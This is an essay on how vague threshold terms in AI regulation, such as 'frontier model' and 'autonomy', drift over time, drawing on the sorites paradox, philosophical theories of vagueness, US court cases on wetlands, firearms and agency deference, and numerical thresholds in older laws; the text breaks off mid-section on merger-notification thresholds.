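# Vague thresholds in AI rules: how terms such as "frontier model", "general-purpose" and "autonomy" drift, and how to write them so that they hold

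## The heap paradox and the parts of a threshold

A threshold is a line in a rule that places a duty on whoever crosses it. Speed limits and income-tax bands are thresholds, and so are the central terms of most rules on advanced artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer a "general-purpose AI model". A 2025 California law puts duties on developers of a "frontier model", roughly a broadly capable model whose training took more than a stated amount of computation. Several AI companies have published safety policies that require them to add safeguards once a model shows enough "autonomy", the ability to carry out long pieces of work without a person directing it.

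Models become more capable and more independent by degrees, and no event marks the point at which one becomes a frontier model or an autonomous one. These terms can therefore undergo definitional drift, a change over time in what a threshold term covers relative to its original purpose. Philosophers have long studied words without sharp boundaries, usually starting with a Greek puzzle about a heap of grain.

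### One grain at a time

The puzzle probably goes back to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name, the sorites paradox, comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument climbs one grain at a time. It shortens to three steps:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If some number of grains does not make a heap, then one grain more does not make a heap either.
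3. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Step 1 is obviously true and step 3 is obviously false. The reasoning that connects them is simple, since it only applies step 2 to one grain, then to two, and so on up to a million. Step 2 therefore seems to be false. But anyone who rejects it seems to accept that there is an exact number of grains that is not a heap but becomes one when a single grain is added. Hardly anyone who uses the word "heap" believes there is such a number.

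A term needs only a few features to fall into this trap. There must be a scale that matters to whether the term applies, the neighbouring points on that scale must differ only trivially, and the term must clearly apply at one end and clearly fail at the other. "Highly autonomous" qualifies. Take as the scale the length of time for which an AI system can work with nobody checking on it:

1. A system that can work unattended for one minute is not highly autonomous.
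2. If a system that can work unattended for some number of minutes is not highly autonomous, then a system that can manage one minute more is not highly autonomous either.
3. Therefore a system that can work unattended for 525,600 minutes, which is a year, is not highly autonomous.

The argument also works in reverse. If we start with the system that works alone for a year and take away a minute at a time, we end up calling the one-minute system highly autonomous. A developer who wants to stay exempt from a rule can use the upward version, and a regulator who wants the rule to cover everyone can use the downward version, which is just as good.

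Measuring autonomy in minutes also makes it seem to have a single scale. One system might work for a week on a narrow job while another lasts an hour on almost anything. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, illustrates the problem with ropes. A good rope is strong and light, and a formula can combine strength with weight, but if there is no common measure of the two, the resulting ranking is a stipulation. A score for autonomy that combined duration with range of tasks would also be a stipulation.

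### Vague, ambiguous or merely broad

People often call a term vague when it is ambiguous or broad instead. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) distinguishes the three with invented words for numbers. The first word applies to every number above 15 and to none below 13, but its definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. It is vague because its meaning is incomplete. The second word is ambiguous because it has two competing definitions, one covering numbers above 15 and the other numbers above 14. The third word covers every number above 15, so it is broad enough to include infinitely many numbers but still precise.

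Ambiguity, breadth and vagueness also need different fixes. "Model" is ambiguous in many AI policies because it can mean the trained network or the product that customers use, and a drafter can fix this by choosing one. "Software" is broad, and a drafter can narrow it by adding conditions. Neither fix helps much with a vague term like "highly autonomous". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that a speaker can declare which sense of an ambiguous word he intended, but he cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Listeners will take that as a special usage for a special purpose. A legislature is free to adopt a special usage, but it should expect people to judge its line by convenience and results, since the word's ordinary meaning cannot show that the line is correct.

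Some scholars classify vagueness differently; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity. It also cites evidence that polling people would not settle what a vague term covers. When asked whether an elevator is a vehicle, people disagree with one another and answer inconsistently themselves.

Ordinary words are also vaguer than Fine's invented one because their borderline regions have blurred edges, while his gap starts and stops at exact numbers. Twilight, for example, lies between day and night, but nobody can say to the second when it begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it defeats several promising legal remedies.

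Anyone who has to rule on a borderline case should also ask what kind of doubt it involves. In the Stanford entry's example, a boy looks as if he might be obese, and his mother can perhaps settle the matter by calculating his body mass index and consulting a weight chart. He is then a borderline case only relative to the methods tried so far. If no possible investigation could settle it, he is an absolute borderline case, and the doubt comes from the concept itself. Doubt about how much computation a developer used is normally relative, and better records will remove it, but doubt about whether a ten-hour system is "highly autonomous" may remain after every possible test. Even then, an owner who concedes that his ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" has conceded that he does not know it is seaworthy, and a company that calls its model borderline is in the same position.

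### Three accounts of the missing line

There are many theories of what goes wrong in step 2. In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) counts epistemicism, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular, and they have quite different implications for a person who must decide.

Epistemicism holds that the line exists but nobody can find it. Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap. Step 2 is then false at one point in the series, and ordinary logic survives. The location of the line depends on how the whole community of speakers uses the word. In Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, a very slight difference in use is enough to give "bald" a slightly more demanding standard, without speakers being able to tell. A person who gives the right answer close to the line therefore does so by luck. A correct ruling exists,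 but the decider will not find it by arguing further about the word. The sensible course is to treat the case as a decision under uncertainty and ask which mistake would do more harm, exempting a dangerous system or burdening a harmless one. Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, takes a harsher view of judges, equating their rulings on borderline cases with lying, according to *May Judges Sometimes Lie?* (2007). Even epistemicism's defenders admit that hidden lines are hard to believe in.

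Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden fact. On Fine's account, a vague sentence is true if it comes out true under every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it comes out false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Every way of sharpening "highly autonomous" puts the line at some minute, so it is true that there is a last minute before the line, although this is not true of any particular minute. Many readers find that hard to accept. The practical consequence, that the wording leaves a choice to the decider, is more attractive. That choice must be consistent across cases. In Fine's example, a blob on the border of pink and red can count as pink under one sharpening and red under another, but never as both under the same one. Similarly, a regulator who holds that a ten-hour system is highly autonomous has also decided that an otherwise identical twelve-hour system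 is. Endicott objects that higher-order vagueness affects the choice as well, because no sharp boundary separates acceptable sharpenings from unacceptable ones, and so the limits of the decider's discretion are unclear too.

Degree theorists measure truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that "this system is not highly autonomous" is fully true at one minute and sinks evenly to fully false at a year. Each extra minute then lowers its truth by about two millionths. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, which many degree theorists adopt, an "if … then" sentence falls short of full truth by exactly the drop in truth from its first half to its second. Each application of step 2 is therefore about 99.9998 per cent true, but over half a million applications the shortfalls add up to a falsehood. This explains better than rival theories why step 2 is so tempting. It also suggests that duties should grow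 by degrees, with light reporting for a system that is somewhat autonomous and strict controls for one that is very much so. But some decisions, such as whether to release a model, are yes or no, and somebody has to justify a score of 0.6 over 0.7. Fine also objected that if "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each half true, the usual rule for "and" makes "the blob is pink and red" half true, when it is plainly false.

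None of these theories provides the line. Lawyers have sometimes hoped to do without one by adopting a default that a rule does not apply where its application is unclear. Endicott accepts that a legal system can adopt such a default, as many do in criminal law, but points out that it is an additional rule that somebody has to choose. The default also leaves some vagueness, because "clearly highly autonomous" gives rise to a sorites argument just as "highly autonomous" does.

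Endicott imagines a million organisers charged under a British statute against raves whose music causes serious distress. Their concerts were identical except that each was imperceptibly quieter than the one before. The first tormented an entire county, and the last was one person listening to "Greensleeves" on a personal stereo. Even an ideally wise judge, who must convict or acquit each organiser, will at some point convict one and acquit the next for materially the same conduct. *Vagueness in Law* (2016) attributes such trouble to the attempt to draw sharp legal boundaries across continuous phenomena, rather than to language. That seems right for AI. Autonomy would still be a matter of degree if we found a better synonym for "autonomous", and whoever draws a line across it will treat near-identical systems differently.

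### The five parts of a threshold

Legislators who accept this usually use a number. Endicott's thesis opens with an Ontario regulation that forbids taking a bullfrog in and around Ottawa unless its shin bone is at least five centimetres long. The drafters may have wanted to avoid words such as "adult" and "large".

Like any threshold, the frog rule has five parts. The purpose is the reason for having the rule. The measure is what somebody checks, and the cut-off is the point on the measure at which the duty begins or ends. The consequence is what happens to whoever is on the wrong side. The decider is the person or body whose finding counts.

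| Part | Bullfrog rule | A typical compute rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Presumably, to let young frogs grow up | To catch models capable enough to do serious harm |
| Measure | Length of the tibia | Arithmetic operations spent on training |
| Cut-off | 5 centimetres | 10^26 operations |
| Consequence | Nobody may take a smaller frog | The developer must, for example, publish a safety plan |
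| Decider | An enforcement officer, then a court | The developer in the first instance, then a regulator or court |

The measure in the right-hand column needs some explanation, since so many AI rules rely on it. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model, and the unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and developers train it on text cut into short pieces called tokens. The usual estimate is:

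training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more.

In 2024, Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That implies training compute of about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the 10^25 cut-off in the EU's AI Act and well under half the 10^26 cut-off in California's law. The same model can therefore be above one legal threshold and below another even when everyone agrees on the facts.

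A number gives the threshold a precise cut-off, which the word could not. With a line at 10^26 operations, step 2 of the sorites argument fails at one known place. A developer who objects that one extra operation makes no real difference is right, but still has to comply. The threshold is still vague in three other places.

One part of a threshold is what to count. Endicott asks about a frog with one tibia over five centimetres and one under, a frog whose tibia passes the mark because of a rare growth, and a frog whose curved tibia measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. The regulation gives an exact length but doesn't settle any of these cases. A compute threshold raises similar questions about whether to count abandoned trial runs, further training after the main run, and the computation another model used to write the training text.

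A second weakness is the link between the number and the rule's purpose. If frogs in a warmer pond reached five centimetres before they could breed, the rule would still be easy to apply, but it would protect the wrong frogs. Compute similarly stands in for capability, but engineers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, so it takes less and less compute to reach a given level of capability.

A threshold also needs a decider. Whoever takes the measurement chooses the method, and for compute that is generally the developer, who keeps the records, makes the estimate and knows the result before anyone else.

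### Four kinds of drift

Stretching is drift through a chain of decisions, each only slightly different from the last. Suppose a company has promised an outside audit of any "highly autonomous" system. Its safety committee clears an agent that can work for two hours unattended. Each weekly update lengthens that time by ten per cent, and each week the committee reasonably finds the new version much like the one it has just cleared. After 48 updates the agent can work alone for eight days, and no auditor has seen it. Philosophers call the spoken version of this a forced march, in which a person has to classify every case in the series, one after another. On Diana Raffman's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the speaker changes her answer at some point and then also reclassifies several of the cases she has just passed. This is easy in conversation, but a committee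 with a file of signed approvals would have to declare some of them mistaken, which gives it a reason to delay changing its answer.

In proxy drift, the written number stays the same while its relation to what it stands for changes. A legislature might set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models below it cannot give useful help to someone building a weapon. If the compute needed for that ability halves every year, after three years a model can have it at 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, without anyone having amended the rule or decided a borderline case. The opposite error can also occur if computation becomes so cheap that many harmless products cross the threshold.

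Gerrymandering, a term from the drawing of electoral districts, means drawing a definition or shaping a product so that a chosen case falls on the wanted side. A hypothetical bill might cover every model above 10^26 FLOP "except models supplied mainly as part of a search service" when only one company in the country sells such a model. Developers can also gerrymander by training two models at 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, so that each stays below the threshold, and selling them behind a single interface. Gerrymandering differs from stretching because it is aimed at a particular case from the start, and it works even when the threshold is an exact number.

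Redefinition is an open change to the text. A company might promise to halt development once a model "can do the work of a junior researcher" and then, as its newest model approaches that level, publish a revised policy that says "can replace an entire research team" instead. This is the easiest kind of drift to detect, since everyone can compare the two versions, but the hardest to judge from the outside, because changing the text is also how the other kinds are repaired. A legislature that lowers its compute threshold after three years of proxy drift has redefined it too, and has brought it closer to its purpose.

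## How courts have handled vague words in statutes

In a lecture at Harvard in 1957, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but Hart asked whether it also bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. The printed lecture, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), describes a general word as having a core of settled cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. A judge in a doubtful case cannot deduce the answer from the word and has to consider what the rule is for.

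Hart later called this feature of legal language "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Waismann used it to mean the possibility of vagueness, which even a word with no borderline cases today may have. A park keeper in 1957, for example, had no reason to wonder whether a delivery robot was a vehicle. Even if drafters deal with every doubtful case they can think of, cases nobody has thought of can still arise, and they arise quickly when the technology is changing fast.

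Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that a rule's application can be in doubt even when a case falls within the core meaning of its words. In his example, some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in a park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think a rule against vehicles in the park was meant to stop them. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as insisting that a rule's wording can never settle a case by itself. If that is right, a company whose product clearly meets a definition can still argue that the rule was not meant to cover it.

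Endicott holds that vagueness cannot be eliminated from law and, more tentatively, that the cases it leaves unsettled are not trivial or marginal. In a later essay, *The Value of Vagueness*, he argues that a vague law can be better than a precise one. For example, a law against leaving children under twelve alone for more than a set number of minutes would catch the parent of a sensible eleven-year-old and miss the parent who left a sick twelve-year-old. A ban on leaving a child "in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering" is vaguer but would handle both cases better.

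*Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* similarly defends words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" because they make people think about their own conduct, although it denies that these words are vague in the philosopher's sense. The drawback is that an official may later judge the same conduct differently, as has happened to many American landowners.

### From the marsh to the ditch

The Clean Water Act of 1972 bans discharging pollutants, including rock and sand, into "navigable waters" without a permit, and defines those as "the waters of the United States". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers enforce it. A landowner who breaks it, even through negligence, can go to prison, and civil fines exceed $60,000 a day. Open water gives way to dry land gradually, and the definition doesn't say where the "waters" end, so lawsuits over the boundary were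 likely.

The first case concerned 80 acres of marshy land near Lake St. Clair in Michigan, which a developer had begun to fill for housing in 1976. Groundwater kept the soil wet, and the wetland extended past the property line to a navigable creek. The lower courts had each drawn a sharp line. The trial judge put the edge of the wetland at 575.5 feet above sea level, while the appeals court required frequent flooding from the neighbouring water. In *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes* (1985), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Army Corps of Engineers. The justices said that shallows, marshes, mudflats, swamps and bogs lie between open water and dry land, and that the Corps had to draw the line somewhere among them. They asked only whether its choice was reasonable, and decided that it was because wetlands filter the water that drains into lakes and slow down floods. If the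 definition covered a wetland that did not matter, the Corps could grant a permit to fill it.

That reasoning rested on ecological connections, which extend beyond the edge of a marsh. The agencies soon claimed any waters that migratory birds used or would use as habitat, which the Corps later admitted meant nearly all waters. The next case, usually known as SWANCC (2001), concerned isolated ponds in an old gravel pit in Illinois, where a group of Chicago suburbs wanted to put a landfill. Like the Michigan marsh, the ponds were useful to wildlife, but they had no link to open water. The Court ruled five to four that the Act did not cover them.

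Within days, the agencies told their field staff to read the ruling narrowly and otherwise to use the "full extent of their authority", but never defined that extent. One appeals court then upheld federal authority over a ditch 32 miles from navigable water. In Rapanos (2006), the main dispute was about Michigan wetlands near ditches and drains that eventually emptied into navigable water at least 11 miles away. Each link from wetland to ditch to stream to river looked much like the one the Court had approved in 1985. Four justices would have deferred to the government, and four would have covered only relatively permanent waters and the wetlands practically indistinguishable from them. Justice Kennedy alone asked whether a wetland had a "significant nexus" with navigable water, meaning a significant effect on the water's chemical, physical and biological condition.

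The agencies based their guidance on Kennedy's test and a long list of factors for applying it. The Corps later found a significant nexus between some wetlands and a river about 120 miles away.

The last case in the series, *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), concerned a small building lot in Idaho. Michael and Chantell Sackett bought it in 2004 and began filling it with dirt and rocks to build a house. The lot lay across a 30-foot road from an unnamed stream, which fed a creek that fed Priest Lake. The EPA grouped the lot with a large fen nearby and found that together they significantly affected the lake. All nine justices ruled for the Sacketts and rejected the significant-nexus test, and five replaced it with the narrower view from *Rapanos*. A wetland is now covered only if it has a continuous surface connection with a relatively permanent body of water that is itself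 covered, so that it is difficult to say where the water ends and the wetland begins.

The Court made the blurred boundary between wetland and water the test. Under the old approach, a new wetland could qualify by resembling the last one officials had claimed. Now it must merge with the lake or river itself, however closely it resembles a wetland already covered. This is a good defence against stretching the term, because the point of comparison no longer shifts with each new case.

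Justice Kavanaugh, writing for four justices, pointed out that wetlands behind the Mississippi's levees would seemingly lose protection under the new test, even where they are part of the flood defences. He also listed borderline questions the test raises, including how difficult it must be to find the boundary between water and wetland, how long a "temporary" interruption in the surface connection may last, and whether a pipe counts as a connection.

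Kavanaugh also argued that part of the old definition had stayed the same. Under eight presidents since 1977, the agencies had always counted a wetland as "adjacent" to a river when only a dike, dune or similar barrier lay between them. Justice Kagan accused the majority of using a remedy for vagueness to narrow a term that was merely broad. She seems right about the barriers, at least, because it was settled that the law covered a marsh behind a dune until the Court ruled otherwise. The majority did say that a landowner cannot take a wetland outside the law by illegally building a barrier across it.

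### Thirty dry days

After *Sackett*, much of the argument moved to the words "relatively permanent". The agencies had already rewritten their definition several times. In 2015 they used distances, automatically covering some waters within 1,500 feet of navigable ones and examining others within 4,000 feet case by case. They repealed that rule in 2019 and issued a narrower one in 2020, which a court struck down in 2021. They issued a broader rule in 2023, months before the Supreme Court rejected its central test.

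In November 2025 the agencies proposed to cover waters that flow or stand all year "or at least during the wet season". Officials promised that this would be the "final word", according to E&E News's *EPA heads back to the drafting board on WOTUS rule*, but seven months later the EPA sent the White House a supplement to it. EPA's *Updated Definition of "Waters of the United States"* (2026), published that September, offers a stricter alternative. Waters would have to be perennial, meaning that in ordinary conditions they contain water every day of the year except during a single regular dry period of up to 30 consecutive days. A stream that dries up for 30 days every August would still count, but one that regularly dries up for ten days twice a year would not.

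The *Rapanos* opinion that the Court adopted in *Sackett* expressly declined to rule out a stream flowing for 290 days a year. Under the 2026 option, such a stream would normally fall outside the Act, because it is dry for 75 days. Some commenters on the earlier proposal warned that any day count would require repeated visits or daily monitoring to tell a 289-day stream from a 290-day one. The day count also depends on a vague word, because drought and other "anomalous" dry spells do not count against a stream. Somebody must decide whether a dry summer is anomalous or normal for the local climate, and the answer may change without any amendment as summers get drier.

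According to a 2026 EPA fact sheet, the alternative would delete the definition of "adjacent", the word at issue in the 1985 case. Jones (2026) reported in *WOTUS comment deadline closes with stakes high* that the comment period closed on 9 October 2026. At the start of November, more than fifty years after Congress wrote the phrase, the agencies had still not chosen between the versions.

### A clause the Court gave up on

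Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which American courts derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process, they can strike down a law that is too vague. The doctrine requires a criminal law to tell ordinary people what it forbids and not to invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause of a criminal statute on these grounds. The majority in *Sackett* later used the same principles as a reason to read the Clean Water Act narrowly.

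Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, a felon caught with a gun faces at least fifteen years in prison, instead of at most ten, if he has three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The Act defined "violent felony" to include burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, plus any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the courts had to decide whether that was a violent felony.

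The Court had already applied the clause to four other crimes, using a different method almost every time. In 2007 it included attempted burglary after comparing it with completed burglary. In 2008 it excluded drunk driving because the offence was not purposeful, violent and aggressive. In 2009 it excluded failing to report to prison, relying on a study of 160 cases that had found no violence. In 2011 it included fleeing from the police in a car, based on statistics and common sense. These methods did not settle whether possessing a shotgun counted, and in *Johnson* Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, gave up trying to find a workable test.

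Scalia found two uncertainties. Judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime, whatever the defendant had really done, and nobody knew how to identify that case. They then had to decide how much risk was "serious", with four rather different crimes as their guide. In the terms used earlier, both the measure and the cut-off were missing. The Court was careful not to condemn the many laws that apply when a person's actual conduct created a "substantial risk". Those laws also have a vague cut-off, but judges applying them have a real event to measure. Justice Alito, the only dissenter, would have saved the clause by applying it to what the defendant did.

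A rule for AI models that pose a "serious risk" may survive a vagueness challenge if the phrase refers to the results of a specified test. It is much more vulnerable if an official must first imagine how a typical model would behave with a typical user. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness outside criminal law, so they might uphold a rule backed only by modest fines but strike down the same wording if the penalty were prison.

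### Bump stocks

*Garland v. Cargill* (2024) involved a definition with the opposite problem. Since 1934, federal law has defined a machinegun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". That test depends on the weapon's mechanism, not its rate of fire.

A bump stock lets a rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder. The recoil pushes the rifle back, the shooter's other hand pushes it forward again, and the trigger bumps against a stationary finger, so the rifle can fire hundreds of rounds a minute. The federal firearms bureau classified a spring-driven version as a machinegun in 2006, but in letters over about a decade it told makers of springless versions that theirs were legal. In October 2017 a gunman used bump stocks to fire on a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people that night. The next year the bureau decided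 that springless bump stocks were machineguns too, and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks and sued.

Cargill won by six votes to three. Justice Thomas reasoned that the trigger resets before every shot, so each shot requires a separate function of the trigger, however fast the rifle fires. He added that the firing is not automatic, because the shooter has to keep pushing forward. Justice Sotomayor's dissent treated the shooter's initial pull as the single function, because the later shots follow from holding the rifle in position. Justice Alito agreed with Thomas about the text, but thought the Congress of 1934 would have seen no important difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock. He said the remedy was for Congress to change the law.

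The definition worked well while rapid fire required a particular kind of trigger mechanism, but then somebody found another way to achieve it. The text was still clear enough for the majority, but its relation to the danger had changed. This is proxy drift in a law that contains no number. The bureau tried to fix the problem by reinterpreting the definition and failed. Its earlier letters made the new interpretation look like a response to events, and people who had relied on that official advice suddenly faced prosecution for keeping what they had bought.

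### Who settles an unclear term

Two weeks after *Cargill*, the Court changed the general rule about who decides such questions. Under the Chevron doctrine of 1984, when a statute was silent or ambiguous, judges accepted the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The 1985 wetlands ruling relied on that doctrine, so the Corps only had to show that its line was reasonable.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the best reading of a statute is, and they may not defer to an agency merely because the text is unclear. They may still give weight to an agency's expertise, especially if the agency has held the same view since the law was new. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain precedent.

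Under the ruling, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" that leaves the agency room for choice. Courts then enforce the limits of that power. A federal regulator that extends "frontier model" to a new kind of system therefore has little protection in court if the statute leaves the term undefined, but much more if it includes the words "as defined by the regulator". The decision interprets a federal statute on administrative procedure, so it does not govern how state courts read state AI laws or how European courts read the EU's.

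Justice Kagan's dissent objected that many unclear terms raise scientific or policy questions that judges are badly placed to answer, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein". Supervaluationists would probably sympathise, since they hold that a borderline case may have no best reading for a judge to find. The majority replied that courts resolve unclear texts every day without declaring them unanswerable. That is true, but judges have to reach a decision, and the fact that they reach one does not show that the answer existed beforehand.

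### How small steps lead to large ones

People often oppose a harmless legal step because they expect a harmful one to follow. Schauer examined this argument in an earlier article, *Slippery Slopes* (1985). Anyone who makes it concedes that the first step is acceptable, so they need a reason to think that later decision-makers will fail to stop before the harmful one. Vague language alone is not enough of a reason, because decision-makers can choose a stopping point, even an arbitrary one, and keep to it. The step's supporters can usually make a slippery slope argument in the opposite direction too.

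Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) gives some of the missing reasons. A city that installs street cameras and promises not to keep the recordings has already paid for most of a permanent surveillance system, so the next council can complete it for little more money. People also often take the existence of a law as evidence that its principle is sound. Opponents save their effort for big changes and overlook each small step. Courts add another mechanism when they feel bound to treat like cases alike.

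A slippery-slope argument is therefore sound when its proponent identifies who will take the next step, explains how the first step makes it easier, and shows why the likely stopping points will not hold. The proponent should also compare the danger with that of refusing the first step. A slippery-slope argument about wetlands passes only part of this test. *Sackett* recounts that the agencies responded to their 1985 victory by claiming more authority and that lower courts deferred to them, which looks like a slope. But the agencies had adopted very broad definitions in the 1970s, before the Supreme Court had approved anything, so the 1985 ruling did not start the expansion. Since 2023 coverage has narrowed, from a lasting surface connection to a wet season and then to 30 dry days, so a conservationist in 2023 could have given a fair warning about what came next, as could a landowner in 1985.

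### When precision pays

If both vague words and exact ones cause trouble, a legislature needs some way to choose between them. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats this as a question of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed", gets much of its content afterwards, when a court applies it. Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to do the research in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply must predict what a court will say, and the court must then work it out. In simplified form, the rule is cheaper if:

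extra cost of writing the rule < number of decisions × saving per decision

Suppose a precise definition costs $2 million more to write than a vague one and saves each user $9,000 in legal advice and enforcement. It pays for itself once 223 people have used it. A definition of wetlands would have far more users than that, since landowners all over the country need to know whether they may move dirt. The *Sackett* majority complained that landowners often had to hire expert consultants to find out whether the law applied to them.

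A law that covers only half a dozen AI developers might apply too rarely to justify writing a detailed rule, which is an argument for a standard. But two assumptions behind this reasoning are doubtful for AI. A standard can wait for its content only if the first bad outcome is tolerable, and some AI rules exist to prevent a catastrophe. A rule has to stay correct long enough to justify the work of writing it, and a technical definition may go out of date within a year or two. Kaplow also notes that precedent can gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, but the clause at issue in *Johnson* was no clearer after four decisions in four years.

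### Where the lessons conflict

The firmest lesson for drafters, from *Johnson*, is that a threshold can survive if either what to measure or where the cut-off lies is unclear, but it should not leave both unclear. *Sackett* supports a second lesson, that officials should compare each new case with a fixed reference point rather than with the last case they approved. An AI company could likewise test every new version of a model against the version it originally assessed.

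It is harder to say how much weight a statute's purpose should have. In 1985, the Supreme Court relied on the Clean Water Act's purpose to read "waters" broadly, which left the definition with no obvious limit. In *Cargill*, a majority refused to let purpose override the mechanism that Congress had described, so devices that do much of what a machinegun does stayed legal. Clear wording protects people from surprises, including an agency changing its mind, but it also lets designers see exactly which features to avoid to stay outside the law. A drafter who wants a rule to be both fair and broad probably has to word it clearly and expressly give somebody the power to revise the wording.

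A long and consistent practice does not guarantee that an agency's reading will survive in court. The firearms bureau's old letters agreed with the reading that won in *Cargill*, but in *Sackett* the Court held that wetlands behind dunes were not covered, even though agencies had agreed for 45 years that they were. Under *Loper Bright*, judges should respect an agency's steady interpretation but are not bound by it. Where the technology changes every few months, an agency may have to change its reading to keep the definition useful, and so lose the weight that decades of consistency would have given it.

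## How fixed numbers in older laws aged and were designed around

A number in a statute prevents most of the court disputes that the words "waters" and "machinegun" caused, but it is still open to proxy drift and gerrymandering. Lawmakers have faced both many times outside AI.

| Law | Number | Purpose | Main kind of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act permits | 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | To control large polluters and leave small ones alone | Proxy drift |
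| US merger notification | Deals worth $50 million | To let officials examine big mergers before they close | Proxy drift, which a yearly adjustment offsets |
| US Dodd-Frank Act | $50 billion in bank assets | To put stricter rules on banks whose failure could hurt the financial system | Redefinition |
| French labour law | 50 employees | To spare small firms the duties of larger ones | Gerrymandering |
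| US chip export controls | A performance score of 4,800 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second | To keep chips for advanced AI out of China | Gerrymandering, then redefinition |

### A hundred tons of a different gas

Under the Clean Air Act, anyone who builds or substantially alters a "major emitting facility" needs a permit and must install the best available pollution controls. Congress defined these facilities as those able to emit 100 tons a year of "any air pollutant" in industries listed in the Act, or 250 tons in other industries. A separate programme requires operating permits above 100 tons a year. A plant that emits 100 tons of soot or sulphur dioxide a year is a substantial industrial site, but burning any ordinary fuel produces so much carbon dioxide that 100 tons of it is very little.

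The difference began to matter in 2010, when the EPA set greenhouse gas limits for cars and concluded that the permit programmes also covered these gases. The 100-ton figure had not changed, but it now took in apartment buildings, schools and churches. The EPA estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014).

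The EPA tried to avoid this with numbers of its own. *Supreme Court Issues Divided Ruling on EPA's Tailoring Rule* (Schulte Roth & Zabel, 2014) explains that the agency would have required permits based on greenhouse gases alone only for sources emitting more than 75,000 or 100,000 tons a year. Those figures were much more sensible, but Congress had not written them, and five justices held that an agency cannot replace a clear statutory number. They said that allowing this would "deal a severe blow to the Constitution's separation of powers", as quoted in *Supreme Court Limits USEPA's Greenhouse Gas Regulations* (Montgomery, Sawula and colleagues, 2014).

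The majority also avoided requiring permits from churches, by deciding that greenhouse gases alone never trigger the permit requirement. Seven justices let the EPA impose greenhouse gas controls on facilities that already needed a permit for other pollutants. Those facilities produced about 83 per cent of the greenhouse gases from American stationary sources, and the rejected thresholds would have covered facilities producing only another 3 per cent. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* argued that the ruling had little effect on greenhouse gas regulation.

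The repair took four years of litigation but reduced coverage very little, because big emitters of carbon dioxide usually emit ordinary pollutants as well. If a federal regulator's compute threshold came to cover thousands of harmless AI models, the regulator might have no second measure to fall back on. Under this ruling, it could not change the threshold unless Congress had given it that power.

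### A threshold that grows with the economy

Congress dealt with the problem in advance when it revised the rules on mergers. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they complete a large merger, so that officials can challenge it in time. In 2000 Congress raised the minimum deal size from $15 million to $50 million and ordered the FTC to adjust the new figure every year for growth in gross national product, a measure of national income:

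threshold = $50 million × (latest gross national product ÷ gross national product in the base year)

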